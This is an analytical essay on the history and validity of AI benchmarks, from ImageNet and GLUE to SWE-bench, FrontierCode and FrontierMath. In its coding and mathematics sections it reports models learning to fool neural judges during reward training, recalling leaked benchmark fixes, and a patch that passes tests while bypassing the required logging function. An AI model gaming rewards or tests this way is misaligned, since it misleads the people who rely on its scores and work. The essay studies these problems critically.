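Nine network designs ranked in the same order on Salaudeen and Hardt's *ImageNot* as on ImageNet, which seems to support the opposite conclusion. ImageNot's pictures came from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned web images. For each of 1,000 new categories, Salaudeen and Hardt used a language model never trained on ImageNet to select the 1,000 images whose captions best matched the category's definition. The two datasets differed enough that a network could tell their pictures apart 97% of the time.

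The new dataset was also much harder. Accuracy ranged from about 40% for AlexNet to 60% for the best design, compared with 57% and 85% on ImageNet. But the best design's accuracy was about 1.5 times AlexNet's on both datasets, and the relative gains for the designs in between matched almost as closely. An experimenter who knows the expected ranking could easily keep adjusting a model until it ranks where expected, so Salaudeen and Hardt gave every design the same tuning budget, fixed in advance.

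The two studies trained their models differently, but this is unlikely to explain their disagreement. Salaudeen and Hardt trained their nine designs from scratch, while Fang and colleagues used models pretrained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues cite a comparison of 500 designs in which ImageNet accuracy was a worse predictor of performance on other datasets when networks were trained from scratch. This suggests that Salaudeen and Hardt used the procedure less likely to preserve the ranking.

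ImageNot kept ImageNet's scale, its use of the web as a source and the task of giving each picture one label. Within those limits, the particular images and the care taken in labeling seem to have had little effect on which architectures performed best, although networks trained on ImageNet's cleaner pictures learned features that were more useful for another dataset. Fang's tasks fell outside those limits, and the newer architectures lost most of their advantage on them.

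How Salaudeen and Hardt chose the nine designs also limited what *ImageNot* could find. They looked partly for designs available in public software libraries, which in practice meant ones that had done well on ImageNet. If someone in 2014 had invented a network that was worse than VGG on clean labels but better on noisy ones, it would probably never have reached those libraries, so it could not have changed the ranking.

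Fang's study suggests that a contest built from more practical tasks would probably have ranked the models somewhat differently. For every task except EuroSAT, a model's average result on the other five tasks helped predict its accuracy even after accounting for ImageNet accuracy, so the practical tasks had something in common that ImageNet did not measure. Such a contest might also have drawn researchers towards better ways of preparing training images. The winner of the protein competition used a single DenseNet-121, a 2017 design that newer networks had already surpassed on ImageNet, and changed how it was trained.

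## GLUE and the move from language tasks to exam questions

While ImageNet entrants all named the object in a photograph, language researchers worked on many separate tasks, such as judging whether a film review was favourable or whether two questions meant the same thing. Most of their systems could do only one of these tasks in 2018. In *GLUE* (2018), Wang, Singh and colleagues combined nine existing English datasets into one benchmark, the General Language Understanding Evaluation, to reward systems that could use what they learned about English in one task to do the others.

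| Task | What the system decides | Training examples |
|---|---|---|
| CoLA | Whether a sentence is grammatical | 8,500 |
| SST-2 | Whether a sentence from a film review is positive or negative | 67,000 |
| MRPC | Whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 3,700 |
| QQP | Whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same | 364,000 |
| STS-B | How similar two sentences are, on a scale from 1 to 5 | 7,000 |
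| MNLI | Whether a sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 393,000 |
| QNLI | Whether a sentence from Wikipedia answers a question | 105,000 |
| RTE | Whether a sentence follows from another | 2,500 |
| WNLI | Whether a pronoun refers to a particular noun | 634 |

GLUE included small datasets on purpose. A system trained from scratch can learn little from 634 examples, so Wang and colleagues expected systems built separately for each task to fall behind. Their best system, which was trained on all the tasks together, scored 70.0, while the best result from training on each task separately was 66.5.

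The GLUE score is the unweighted average of a model's scores on the nine tasks, so WNLI's 146 test questions count as much as the 391,000 pairs in the Quora test.

Four of the tasks involve inference, which means deciding whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise). In one example, the premise is "I have never seen a hummingbird not flying" and the hypothesis is that the speaker has never seen a hummingbird. The premise neither implies nor contradicts the hypothesis, because the speaker may or may not have seen hummingbirds in flight, so the right label is "neutral". Swapping the two sentences changes the label to "entailment", because someone who has never seen a hummingbird has never seen one sitting still. The two sentences share almost all their words, so a system that only compares vocabulary can't tell the two cases apart. The example comes from a set of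 1,100 that the GLUE team wrote for diagnosing errors and left out of the average score.

### BERT and the GLUE format

Six months after GLUE appeared, Google released BERT, a neural network that learns in two stages. In pretraining, it reads 3.3 billion words from books and Wikipedia, with some of the words hidden, and learns to predict the missing words and to judge whether one passage followed another in the original text. This stage doesn't require anyone to label the text. In fine-tuning, researchers train the network a little further on labelled examples for one task. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) reports that fine-tuning took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised processors.

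Fine-tuning for a new task requires only one new layer. The network turns a text into a list of 1,024 numbers, $C$, and the new layer multiplies them by a table of weights, $W$, to get a probability for each label:

$$P = \text{softmax}(C W^\top)$$

Softmax converts any list of scores into probabilities that add up to 1. MNLI has three labels, so $W$ contains 3 × 1,024 = 3,072 weights, compared with 340 million in the pretrained network. One pretrained network can therefore be used for any task that takes one or two short texts and returns a label, as nearly all GLUE tasks do.

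BERT scored 80.5 on GLUE, compared with 72.8 for GPT, a similar network that OpenAI had released a few months earlier. BERT met GLUE's aim only in part, because Devlin and colleagues started from the same model but fine-tuned a separate copy for each of the nine tasks, so no single finished model handled them all.

GLUE did not cause the two-stage design. Devlin and colleagues cite work from 2015 that pretrained a network on unlabelled text and then fine-tuned it, and they note that vision researchers already fine-tuned networks pretrained on ImageNet. BERT also set records on question-answering tests outside GLUE, so it would have attracted attention without GLUE.

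Some of BERT's details suit GLUE's tasks. Devlin and colleagues added the exercise about consecutive passages because inference and question answering depend on how two texts relate. When they removed it, accuracy on QNLI fell from 88.4% to 84.9%, while accuracy on film reviews hardly changed. BERT also uses the words on both sides of a gap, whereas GPT reads from left to right. When the team made a version of BERT that read from left to right, accuracy on MRPC fell from 86.5% to 77.5%. Using both sides helps a system label a finished text, but it is awkward for writing one word at a time. However, researchers had worked on sentence-pair tasks for years before GLUE collected them, so those older tasks probably explain these choices better than the new leaderboard does.

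GLUE's influence is clearer in later work, where researchers raised BERT's score by fine-tuning it on several GLUE tasks together, or on a large related dataset before a small one. In *SuperGLUE*, Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2019) thought that GLUE's variety and lack of restrictions on model design had made it particularly well suited to showing what pretraining could do. That seems about right, since GLUE showed the strength of an existing idea and gave researchers a common score to improve.

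### Passing the human baselines

*Human vs. Muppet* (Nangia and Bowman, 2019) measured how much room for improvement remained on GLUE by hiring crowdworkers to take the test. The workers received brief instructions and 20 practice examples for each task. Taking the majority answer of five workers on up to 500 test items per task gave an average score of 87.1. A model beat that score within weeks, and Wang's team was already preparing SuperGLUE, which kept GLUE's two hardest tasks and added six others, some of them about whole paragraphs. People scored 89.8 on SuperGLUE, and the team's best version of BERT scored 71.5. Models took about a year and a half to close that gap.

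| Date | Benchmark | System | Score | Human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early July 2019 | GLUE | XLNet | 88.4 | 87.1 |
| 29 December 2020 | SuperGLUE | DeBERTa (Microsoft), one model | 89.9 | 89.8 |
| 5 January 2021 | SuperGLUE | T5 + Meena (Google) | 90.2 | 89.8 |
| 6 January 2021 | SuperGLUE | DeBERTa, several models combined | 90.3 | 89.8 |

In *Microsoft's neural language AI model surpasses human performance in SuperGLUE test*, Endicott credits Google with passing the SuperGLUE baseline first, but *DeBERTa* (2020) dates Microsoft's single-model result to a week earlier.

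Each victory over people depended heavily on one task. On GLUE it was WNLI, where for more than a year no system had done better than 65.1%, the score for always giving the more common answer. Then researchers found a way to generate extra training examples, and the best accuracy rose to 90.4%. A gain of that size adds 25.3 ÷ 9 = 2.8 points to the GLUE average, more than twice XLNet's lead over the crowdworkers. On SuperGLUE it was MultiRC, in which a system marks each candidate answer to a question about a paragraph as true or false. When MultiRC is excluded from the scores in *DeBERTa*, the single model averages 91.9 and people average 93.1.

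The human score on MultiRC may also be too low. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) could not find out what MultiRC's four annotators earned. Workers on another SuperGLUE task earned $3.60 an hour. On most of the tasks, people answered only 100 questions, while the systems answered the full test. Some of the official answers are also wrong. One passage says that shower gel is a perfectly good substitute for shampoo, yet the official answer is that washing your hair with it is bad.

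The comparison also did not account for how much practice the workers and BERT had. The workers saw 20 pairs of Quora questions, while BERT saw 364,000. When Nangia and Bowman limited BERT to 500 training examples per task, its average score fell to 68.5. GLUE's makers had hoped to encourage learning from little data, but five of the nine tasks either had more than 60,000 examples or could use examples from a task that did.

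### Shortcuts in the inference data

The best systems of mid-2019 scored 0.42 on GLUE's diagnostic items, while experts scored 0.80. Guessing would score 0 and a perfect result 1. Two experiments help explain how systems could do so well on the main inference tasks but so much worse on these items.

Crowdworkers wrote the hypotheses in MNLI and an older collection, SNLI. For each premise, a worker wrote one sentence that must be true, one that might be true and one that must be false. One SNLI premise describes a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. Its hypotheses are that at least three people are on the dock, that she sells the sticks to provide for her family, and that she is not taking money for them.

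Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It chose the right label for 67.0% of SNLI and about 53% of MNLI, compared with about 35% for always giving the most common label. It could do this because the workers who wrote the hypotheses left clues to the label. They often wrote a false sentence by adding "no" or "never", a possibly true one by adding a purpose, and a true one by replacing a specific word such as "dog" with "animal". Many false sentences mentioned cats, probably because many of the original pictures showed dogs.

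The team then split the test items by whether this classifier got them right. On SNLI, one of the strongest inference systems of the time scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on those it got wrong. Since 72.7% is far above chance, the system could do some real inference, but less than its overall score of 86.5% suggested.

In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) tested for a different shortcut, which is to assume that a premise implies any hypothesis whose words all appear in it. In the MNLI training data, this rule gives the right answer in 2,158 cases and the wrong one in 261, so it is right 89% of the time when it applies. Their test, HANS, has equal numbers of items where the rule works and where it fails. The rule fails, for example, on "the doctor was paid by the actor", which does not imply that the doctor paid the actor.

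BERT had scored 84% on MNLI. On the HANS items where the shortcut fails, BERT and three other systems mostly scored below 10%. Random guessing would score 50%. When a hypothesis swapped the subject and object, BERT got every item wrong. Crowdworkers also found HANS hard, scoring 76%, but they made about as many mistakes on items where the shortcut works as on items where it fails, so they were probably not using it.

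McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 sentence pairs of the HANS type to BERT's training data, and it did very well on new ones. The weakness had therefore come mainly from the data, not the network's design. BERT's MNLI accuracy rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so anyone comparing benchmark scores would have had almost no reason to prefer the version without the shortcut.

### MMLU and multiple-choice exams

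GLUE and SuperGLUE supplied training data for every task, and the leading systems fine-tuned on it. In 2020 OpenAI's GPT-3 popularised prompting, in which a user describes a task in writing, perhaps with a few examples, and the model attempts it without further training. *BERTs are Generative In-Context Learners* (2024) reports that DeBERTa, with one example per task in the prompt, averaged 68.4 on SuperGLUE, more than 20 points below its fine-tuned result. GPT-3, which is over 100 times larger, averaged 68.9. The leaderboard had rewarded performance after training on thousands of examples, which was a poor guide to how a model would handle a new request.

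MMLU, which Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released in 2020, suited the new way of working. It has 14,042 four-choice test questions in 57 subjects, including law, medicine and physics. It was meant to test specialist knowledge, whereas SuperGLUE excluded tasks that required it, such as those based on medical notes. Neither benchmark includes tasks that require a system to write at length, because no program could mark free text reliably.

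A typical question might ask which organ produces insulin and offer the liver, the pancreas, the kidney and the spleen. The model earns a point for choosing the pancreas, whether it understands diabetes or has merely seen the two words together many times. If it knows a share $k$ of the answers and guesses the rest, its expected score is

$$k + \frac{1 - k}{4}$$

so a model that knows 60% of the answers can expect 70%. A blank earns no more than a mistake, so the model should always guess. Accuracy on such a test rewards wide reading and some reasoning. It gives no credit for explaining an answer, noticing that a question is confused or asking for missing information.

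MMLU soon mattered outside research. In the essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt notes that technology executives recite their companies' MMLU scores to shareholders. That gives developers a strong motive to raise the score, and filtering web text, as in the BETR experiments, is one way to do it. This evidence doesn't establish how much of the work that went into recall would otherwise have gone elsewhere. Models trained to predict text from the whole internet would have learned many facts under any benchmark.

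### Training on the test task

When every GLUE entrant received the same training examples, a higher score usually meant a better method. Developers of modern language models choose their own training data, and some include far more exam-style questions than others. Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo, Florian Dorner and Hardt call this "training on the test task". The model is trained on the format and the kind of knowledge needed for the test. This differs from cheating because the model need not have seen any of the test questions.

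Their correction is the equal preparation that Hardt proposes, with enough fine-tuning that earlier practice no longer makes much difference. Suppose an older model scores 50% and a newer one 60%. If they score 64% and 65% after identical practice, nine of the ten points came from preparation. (These figures are invented.)

Dominguez-Olmedo and his co-authors found a similar pattern on MMLU and GSM8K. Newer models beat older ones trained with similar amounts of computing power, but most of that advantage disappeared once all the models were fine-tuned on the same data. Models pretrained with more computing power still did better.

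The correction restores part of GLUE's procedure and has a similar drawback, because it measures what a model could do after fine-tuning, while most people use the model as released. A developer's extra preparation may benefit those users if it helps with more than exams. Outsiders can also apply the correction only to models they can fine-tune, which rules out many commercial systems.

### Whether a finite benchmark can measure general ability

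In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), Raji, Bender and colleagues object to the idea of a general benchmark. Their title comes from a Sesame Street book in which Grover visits a museum that supposedly contains everything in the world. The museum has rooms for carrots and for things that tickle, and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

Raji and colleagues start from the fact that any dataset is a limited collection that particular people made for particular purposes. A dataset could still represent a general ability if its makers had sampled that ability systematically, using some theory of its parts. GLUE's makers instead chose from existing datasets. SuperGLUE's makers asked colleagues for proposals, then rejected many because of licences, awkward formats or scores that were already too high. The resulting benchmarks cover only English text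 and barely test how meaning depends on the speaker's situation. They also mix knowledge of a language, which is fairly self-contained, with knowledge of the world, which has no limit. Raji and colleagues argue that adding tasks would not help. They blame such benchmarks for inflated claims, and quote Microsoft's statement that DeBERTa's SuperGLUE score "marks an important milestone toward general AI".

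Defenders of broad benchmarks can reply that a test doesn't need to contain everything to predict performance elsewhere. GLUE had some of this predictive power. On SWAG, a separate test of choosing the most likely continuation of a scene, a system using the earlier pretraining method ELMo scored 59.2%, GPT 78.0% and BERT 86.3%. Systems of the same three kinds had ranked in the same order on GLUE.

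That order held among systems fine-tuned on the task being tested, but it no longer held once people began using models without fine-tuning them. Declerck and colleagues cite tests in which an early version of ChatGPT, without fine-tuning, scored 58.0% on COPA, a SuperGLUE task about cause and effect where guessing gets 50%. The specialised systems at the top of the leaderboard scored 97% to 99%. Most people would still have preferred ChatGPT, because it could also do things like draft a letter or explain a joke.

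Hardt adds that when a benchmark combines many tasks into one ranking, the result can depend more on irrelevant entrants as the tasks become more varied. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three, and the benchmark ranks models by the sum of their places, lowest total first. A leads with 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, against 2 + 2 + 1 = 5 for B. Now two weak models enter, come last on the first two tasks, and finish between B and A on the third. A's total rises to 6 while B's stays at 5, so B takes the lead although neither model has changed. GLUE's average of raw scores avoids this problem, but it lets a task with an unusually wide range of scores dominate, as WNLI did.

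People who rely on benchmarks at work seem to treat them as rough guides. For *More than Marketing?*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2024) interviewed 19 researchers, product developers and policy specialists in the United States. The interviewees were comfortable using scores to compare models. A low score could stop a company from deploying a model, but a high one was not enough to justify deployment, and many product teams wrote their own tests. Academics were more satisfied, perhaps because a published score is closer to what they need. The sample is small, but the answers fit the other evidence. A broad average helps narrow a choice among similar models but is weak evidence for claims about language understanding in general.

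Recent reviews suggest that the problems Raji and colleagues described are still common. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 110 critical publications from 2014 to 2024, more than half of them from 2023 or later, and lists weak construct validity among the recurring faults. Eriksson and colleagues found these works by following citations outwards from Raji's paper and kept only those mainly about shortcomings, so their review shows what critics object to but doesn't measure how often benchmarks fail. Bean and colleagues provide a better guide to frequency, having found that only about half of new benchmarks came with any evidence of construct validity. Weak validity could also have legal consequences, since Eriksson and colleagues expect benchmarks to help determine which general-purpose models the EU's AI Act treats as posing systemic risk.

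Bean and colleagues advise designers to define the ability they want to measure and to keep other abilities out of the test as far as possible. HANS shows that this can work for a narrow question. McCoy and colleagues chose nouns and verbs that made every sentence equally plausible, so that a doctor was as likely to pay an actor as the reverse. A system could not use information about doctors and actors as a substitute for working out the grammar.

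## Mathematics and code that a computer can mark

GLUE and MMLU left out long written answers, which no program could mark reliably. This limit applies less to mathematics and programming. A solution may fill several pages, but a computer can compare the final number with the right one, or run the submitted code to test whether it works. No person has to read the solution, so researchers can repeat the check millions of times, both to rank models and to reward them in reinforcement learning.

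### One round of training on a coding problem

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, described its version of this training in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Suppose the problem is to write a program that returns the second-largest distinct number in a list. With this method, the model makes 16 separate attempts, each with written reasoning and a program. A computer then runs every program on prepared test cases. For the list 9, 9, 7 the right output is 7, so a program that sorts the list and takes the second entry fails.

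In the simplest version, an attempt earns 1 if it passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. The training procedure compares each reward $r_i$ with the other rewards for the same problem:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If four of the 16 attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each passing attempt gets an advantage $A_i$ of about +1.73 and each failing one about −0.58. The update then changes the model's weights to make text like the passing attempts more likely and text like the failing ones less likely. Two other terms in the formula keep each update small and stop the model from drifting too far from an earlier version. If all 16 attempts pass, or all fail, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the problem. Training therefore needs problems that the model can solve only some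 of the time.

Guo and colleagues used 32 questions at each step, with 16 attempts at each question, for 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million attempts in total. Their first model, R1-Zero, learned from this procedure alone, without any examples of human reasoning. Its accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, well above the average human competitor. It also wrote longer answers, and more often checked its work and tried other approaches, although the reward depended only on the final answer and its format.

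R1-Zero wrote poorly and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek trained a second model, R1, in several stages. In the table, AlpacaEval is a benchmark that estimates which answers users would prefer, and Codeforces is a website for programming contests.

| Training that DeepSeek had just added | AIME 2024 | Codeforces percentile | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small set of worked examples | 59.0 | 84.5 | 50.1 |
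| Rewards for checkable reasoning | 74.0 | 90.5 | 55.8 |
| More examples, including general writing | 78.1 | 92.1 | 62.1 |
| Checkable rewards plus learned preference rewards | 79.8 | 96.3 | 87.6 |

Rewards for reasoning raised the AIME score by 15 points and the AlpacaEval score by less than six. The last stage, which added rewards from a model of people's preferences, raised AlpacaEval much more than AIME. AIME had less room to improve by then because the model had already had a lot of training on reasoning, but the pattern still suggests that abilities improved mainly where DeepSeek could reward them.

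How quickly a computer could check the work also mattered. DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on software engineering because the tests took too long to run, and Guo and colleagues report no large improvement in that area over the company's previous model.

### SWE-bench and its hidden tests

Many programmers keep their projects on GitHub, a website where users can report a fault (an "issue") and propose a change to fix it (a "pull request"). *SWE-bench* (2023) used these records to build a benchmark of 2,294 issues from 12 projects in the programming language Python. The best model at the time solved 1.96% of them. According to *SWE-bench February 2026 leaderboard update* (Willison, 2026), 850 of the issues came from the web framework Django and 386 from the algebra package SymPy, which together make up more than half the benchmark.

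A model receives the text of an issue and the code from before the fix, and it has to edit the code to resolve the issue. The grader then runs two sets of tests that the model never sees. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second passes both before and after the original fix, so it catches changes that break something else. The model gets credit only if its change passes every test.

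In August 2024 OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 problems. Three software engineers had reviewed each candidate problem to weed out vague issues and unfair tests. AI companies were soon routinely quoting their scores when they released models. On 23 February 2026, when the best score was 80.9%, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that it had stopped reporting results, and it advised other developers to do the same.

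One reason was that many tests rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had at least six engineers examine each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 tries. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems. One problem was based on a request for a diagram tool to display the types of variables. The hidden tests required a function named `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the issue, so a working solution that used another name failed. In another problem, the original pull request had fixed three issues and the tests checked all three, but the description given to the model covered only one.

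OpenAI's second reason was that models had seen the answers. The problems and their fixes are public, and AI developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some original fixes, sometimes word for word.

These two faults made each other worse. The 59.4% amounts to about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, so a capable model that had not memorized the fixes might have struggled to score much above 84%. A model could score higher by recalling what the tests required. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in its reasoning on one of them it recalled a parameter that Django had introduced in a later version. The hidden tests required that parameter, though the issue did not clearly specify it. Near the top of the leaderboard, extra points increasingly came from exposure to the benchmark, even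 if no developer intended to cheat.

An earlier review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that only 5–10% of the problems were flawed. It based this partly on the fact that maintainers had merged all the original fixes, but maintainers merging a good fix have no reason to check whether someone who had read only the issue could pass its tests.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark built in much the same way, as a replacement. Scores on its public problems rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. After auditing it too, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimating that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Some had tests that were too strict, and others had tests that an incomplete fix could pass. Programmers write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with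 colleagues, and seldom try to make them accept every valid solution.

### Patches that maintainers would reject

Maintainers may reject a solution even if it passes sound tests. In *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how often this happens. It asked four maintainers of three SWE-bench projects to review 296 pull requests by AI models as they normally would. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each one. They also reviewed 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them.

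METR therefore expressed its results as a share of that 68%. If maintainers accepted 34% of a model's solutions, its adjusted score would be 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the solutions that passed the automatic tests, and scores based on their decisions were on average 24 percentage points lower than scores based on the tests. Some of the rejected changes did not properly fix the issue or broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions.

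METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which favored the models, but the models couldn't revise their work after criticism, as a human contributor could have. METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what models can do. Better instructions might remove many of the complaints, and the newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

The size of the gap is good evidence that SWE-bench scores overstated how much usable work the models produced. It is much less certain that optimizing for tests widened the gap. Maintainers' approval rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test score, but this difference was only marginally significant. When METR looked only at the leading models, it shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

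### FrontierCode and the maintainer's standards

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, has tried to build maintainers' standards into the scoring. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how maintainers of 36 projects wrote tasks from their own code, spending more than 40 hours on each. For every task, they listed the faults that would make them refuse a change. A solution with any of these faults scores zero. Any other solution's score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets, including lesser ones such as readability.

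The grader still runs hidden tests, but it also checks whether a change touches code it should have left alone. It runs the model's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. A language model assesses qualities such as style against written instructions. Another tool can adapt the hidden tests when a valid solution uses different names, which addresses the `get_annotation` problem.

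In one task, Claude Opus 4.8 had to send every warning in a program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. For warnings several lines long, it used the function only for the first line and printed the rest directly to the screen. The output was identical, so the code would have passed an ordinary test. But if someone later changed the function to save warnings in a file, only the first line of each multi-line warning would be saved. The maintainers treated this as a reason to reject the model's change.

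Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), released in October, has larger tasks from more projects and 43% more criteria that can block a merge. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, when a user reports a bug in one part of a program, a careful programmer also fixes the same bug in a similar part without being told. The table gives scores for some of the models Cognition tested at release.

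| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |

Cognition's own model, SWE-2, fell from third on version 1.1 to sixth on the harder version among the eight models in the company's full comparison. Cognition made SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by about six points on both versions. The benefit of the extra training carried over to the harder test, which suggests that tuning to version 1.1 didn't cause the fall, even though other developers' models did far better on the harder test.

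Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private to avoid the leaks that damaged SWE-bench Verified, but this also makes it hard for outsiders to check how well the criteria match maintainers' decisions. Directly comparing FrontierCode scores with blind reviews like METR's would help.

### FrontierMath and problems without a known answer

Mathematicians wrote the problems in FrontierMath, a benchmark run by Epoch AI, specifically to test AI. The hardest group, Tier 4, began with 50 problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers each did a few weeks of research in their own field and condensed the result into a question with a checkable answer, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位 (QbitAI). A model submits a short program that returns the answer, often a whole number. The model earns one point for a right answer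 and none otherwise, and nobody marks the reasoning.

When Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%, and Epoch AI suggested that some of the problems might resist AI for decades. GPT-5 Pro later set a record of 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38%. On a revised version, GPT-5.6 Sol reached 83.0%, Claude Fable 5 90.2% and, in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra 97.6%. Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch AI declared the benchmark saturated.

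Changes to the test account for some of this rise. In November 2025, Epoch AI let models use ten times as much text per problem, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* corrected 12 problems and dropped seven. The original version may therefore have marked right answers wrong on as many as 19 of its 50 problems. But corrections on that scale could not have raised scores from 5% to nearly 100% unless the models had also improved greatly.

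OpenAI funded FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 private problems in the original Tier 4, so it could have gamed the benchmark. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. Gaming would produce the opposite pattern, and the difference is not statistically significant.

A model can sometimes reach the right number without understanding why it is right, for example by calculating small cases and guessing the pattern. Jay Pantone, the mathematician who wrote the last unsolved problem, said earlier models had found numerical shortcuts, whereas Astra's solution was close to his own.

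Stronger evidence comes from problems that nobody had solved. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, lists several that AI settled in 2026. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In July, the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when certain functions can be reversed.

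In October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the model completely solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. For 42%, it supplied complete proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Only 78 of the results were counterexamples, so the model could do much more than search for easily verified objects.

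Lean is also a far better check than an answer key. A correct answer on Tier 4 is only evidence that a model can do mathematics, while a valid proof of an open problem is new mathematics, provided that the formal statement matches the original question. Such proofs are still difficult to produce under controlled conditions. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models 68 open problems and a budget of $300 for each, with no human help. GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none.

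Checkable rewards probably account for part of this ability. DeepSeek's experiment isolates their effect on competition problems quite well, because R1-Zero had no other kind of training after learning to predict text. The evidence for the latest models is less direct. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model to years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment, without separating their contributions.

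### What the checks leave out

A Lean proof earns full marks whether or not anyone can follow it. Leech and colleagues note that OpenAI published its prompts, and summaries of the model's attempts, for only ten of the results. In his blog post *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) says he knows of no direct practical use for any of them, but expects that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find many uses. The checks also do not reward a model for choosing a question worth answering, because someone else has already chosen the question.

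The quality of a software design may become apparent only when another programmer has to change it two years later, which is too late to provide a reward during training. FrontierCode instead uses a maintainer's prediction of the outcome. This works for `LOG_WARNING()` because an experienced programmer can foresee the trouble, but it doesn't cover consequences that no maintainer thought to write down. Cognition still lists unstated constraints and long-term consequences among the things that models handle badly.

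FrontierCode's method shows that experts can make some matters of taste checkable if they spend enough time describing them. But a model can exploit a written criterion. Guo and colleagues refused to let a neural network judge reasoning during training because they had seen models learn to fool such judges, and FrontierCode relies on one to assess style. Its task writers look for weaknesses in advance by trying to pass with deliberately bad solutions, but they will probably find fewer than a model would over millions of rewarded attempts.

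### Benchmarks and paying customers

Companies also had a commercial reason to improve their models' programming. Cognition's annualized revenue rose from $492 million in May 2026 to over $1 billion in September, according to the AI industry publication Turing Post. With a market of that size, developers would surely have trained models to write code even if nobody had published SWE-bench.

Customer demand does not explain all of the labs' choices. In 2025 DeepSeek trained heavily on contest puzzles, which few customers need solved, and lightly on software engineering, which many would pay for. Both had well-known benchmarks, so the most likely explanation is the one DeepSeek gave, that contest answers were quicker to check. Few people buy mathematical proofs either, but OpenAI helped pay for FrontierMath and put Astra's score on the benchmark's Tier 4 near the top of its launch announcement.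 Publicity probably encouraged this work, as did the hope that training on mathematics would improve reasoning in general.

Some improvements fit demand better than benchmarks. METR found that the main advance from Claude Opus 4 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 was in code quality, which SWE-bench did not score and which FrontierCode would not measure until the following year. Customers also care about price. When training SWE-2, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) explains, the company used the reward

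$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

where $S$ is 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failure, $C$ is its cost, and $\lambda_e$ sets how heavily cost counts at a given level of effort. Suppose two attempts both succeed, one at a cost of $2 and the other at $6, and $\lambda_e$ is 0.05 per dollar. Their rewards are 0.9 and 0.7, so the model learns to prefer the cheaper one, although a leaderboard that counted only successes would rank them equally.

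## Chatbot Arena and competition for users' votes

Much of what people ask of a chatbot, such as a cover letter or advice about a quarrel, has no answer key. Chatbot Arena ranks language models on such requests by having the people who make them vote on the answers. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, opened the site in April 2023, and AI companies soon began citing its rankings when they released new models.

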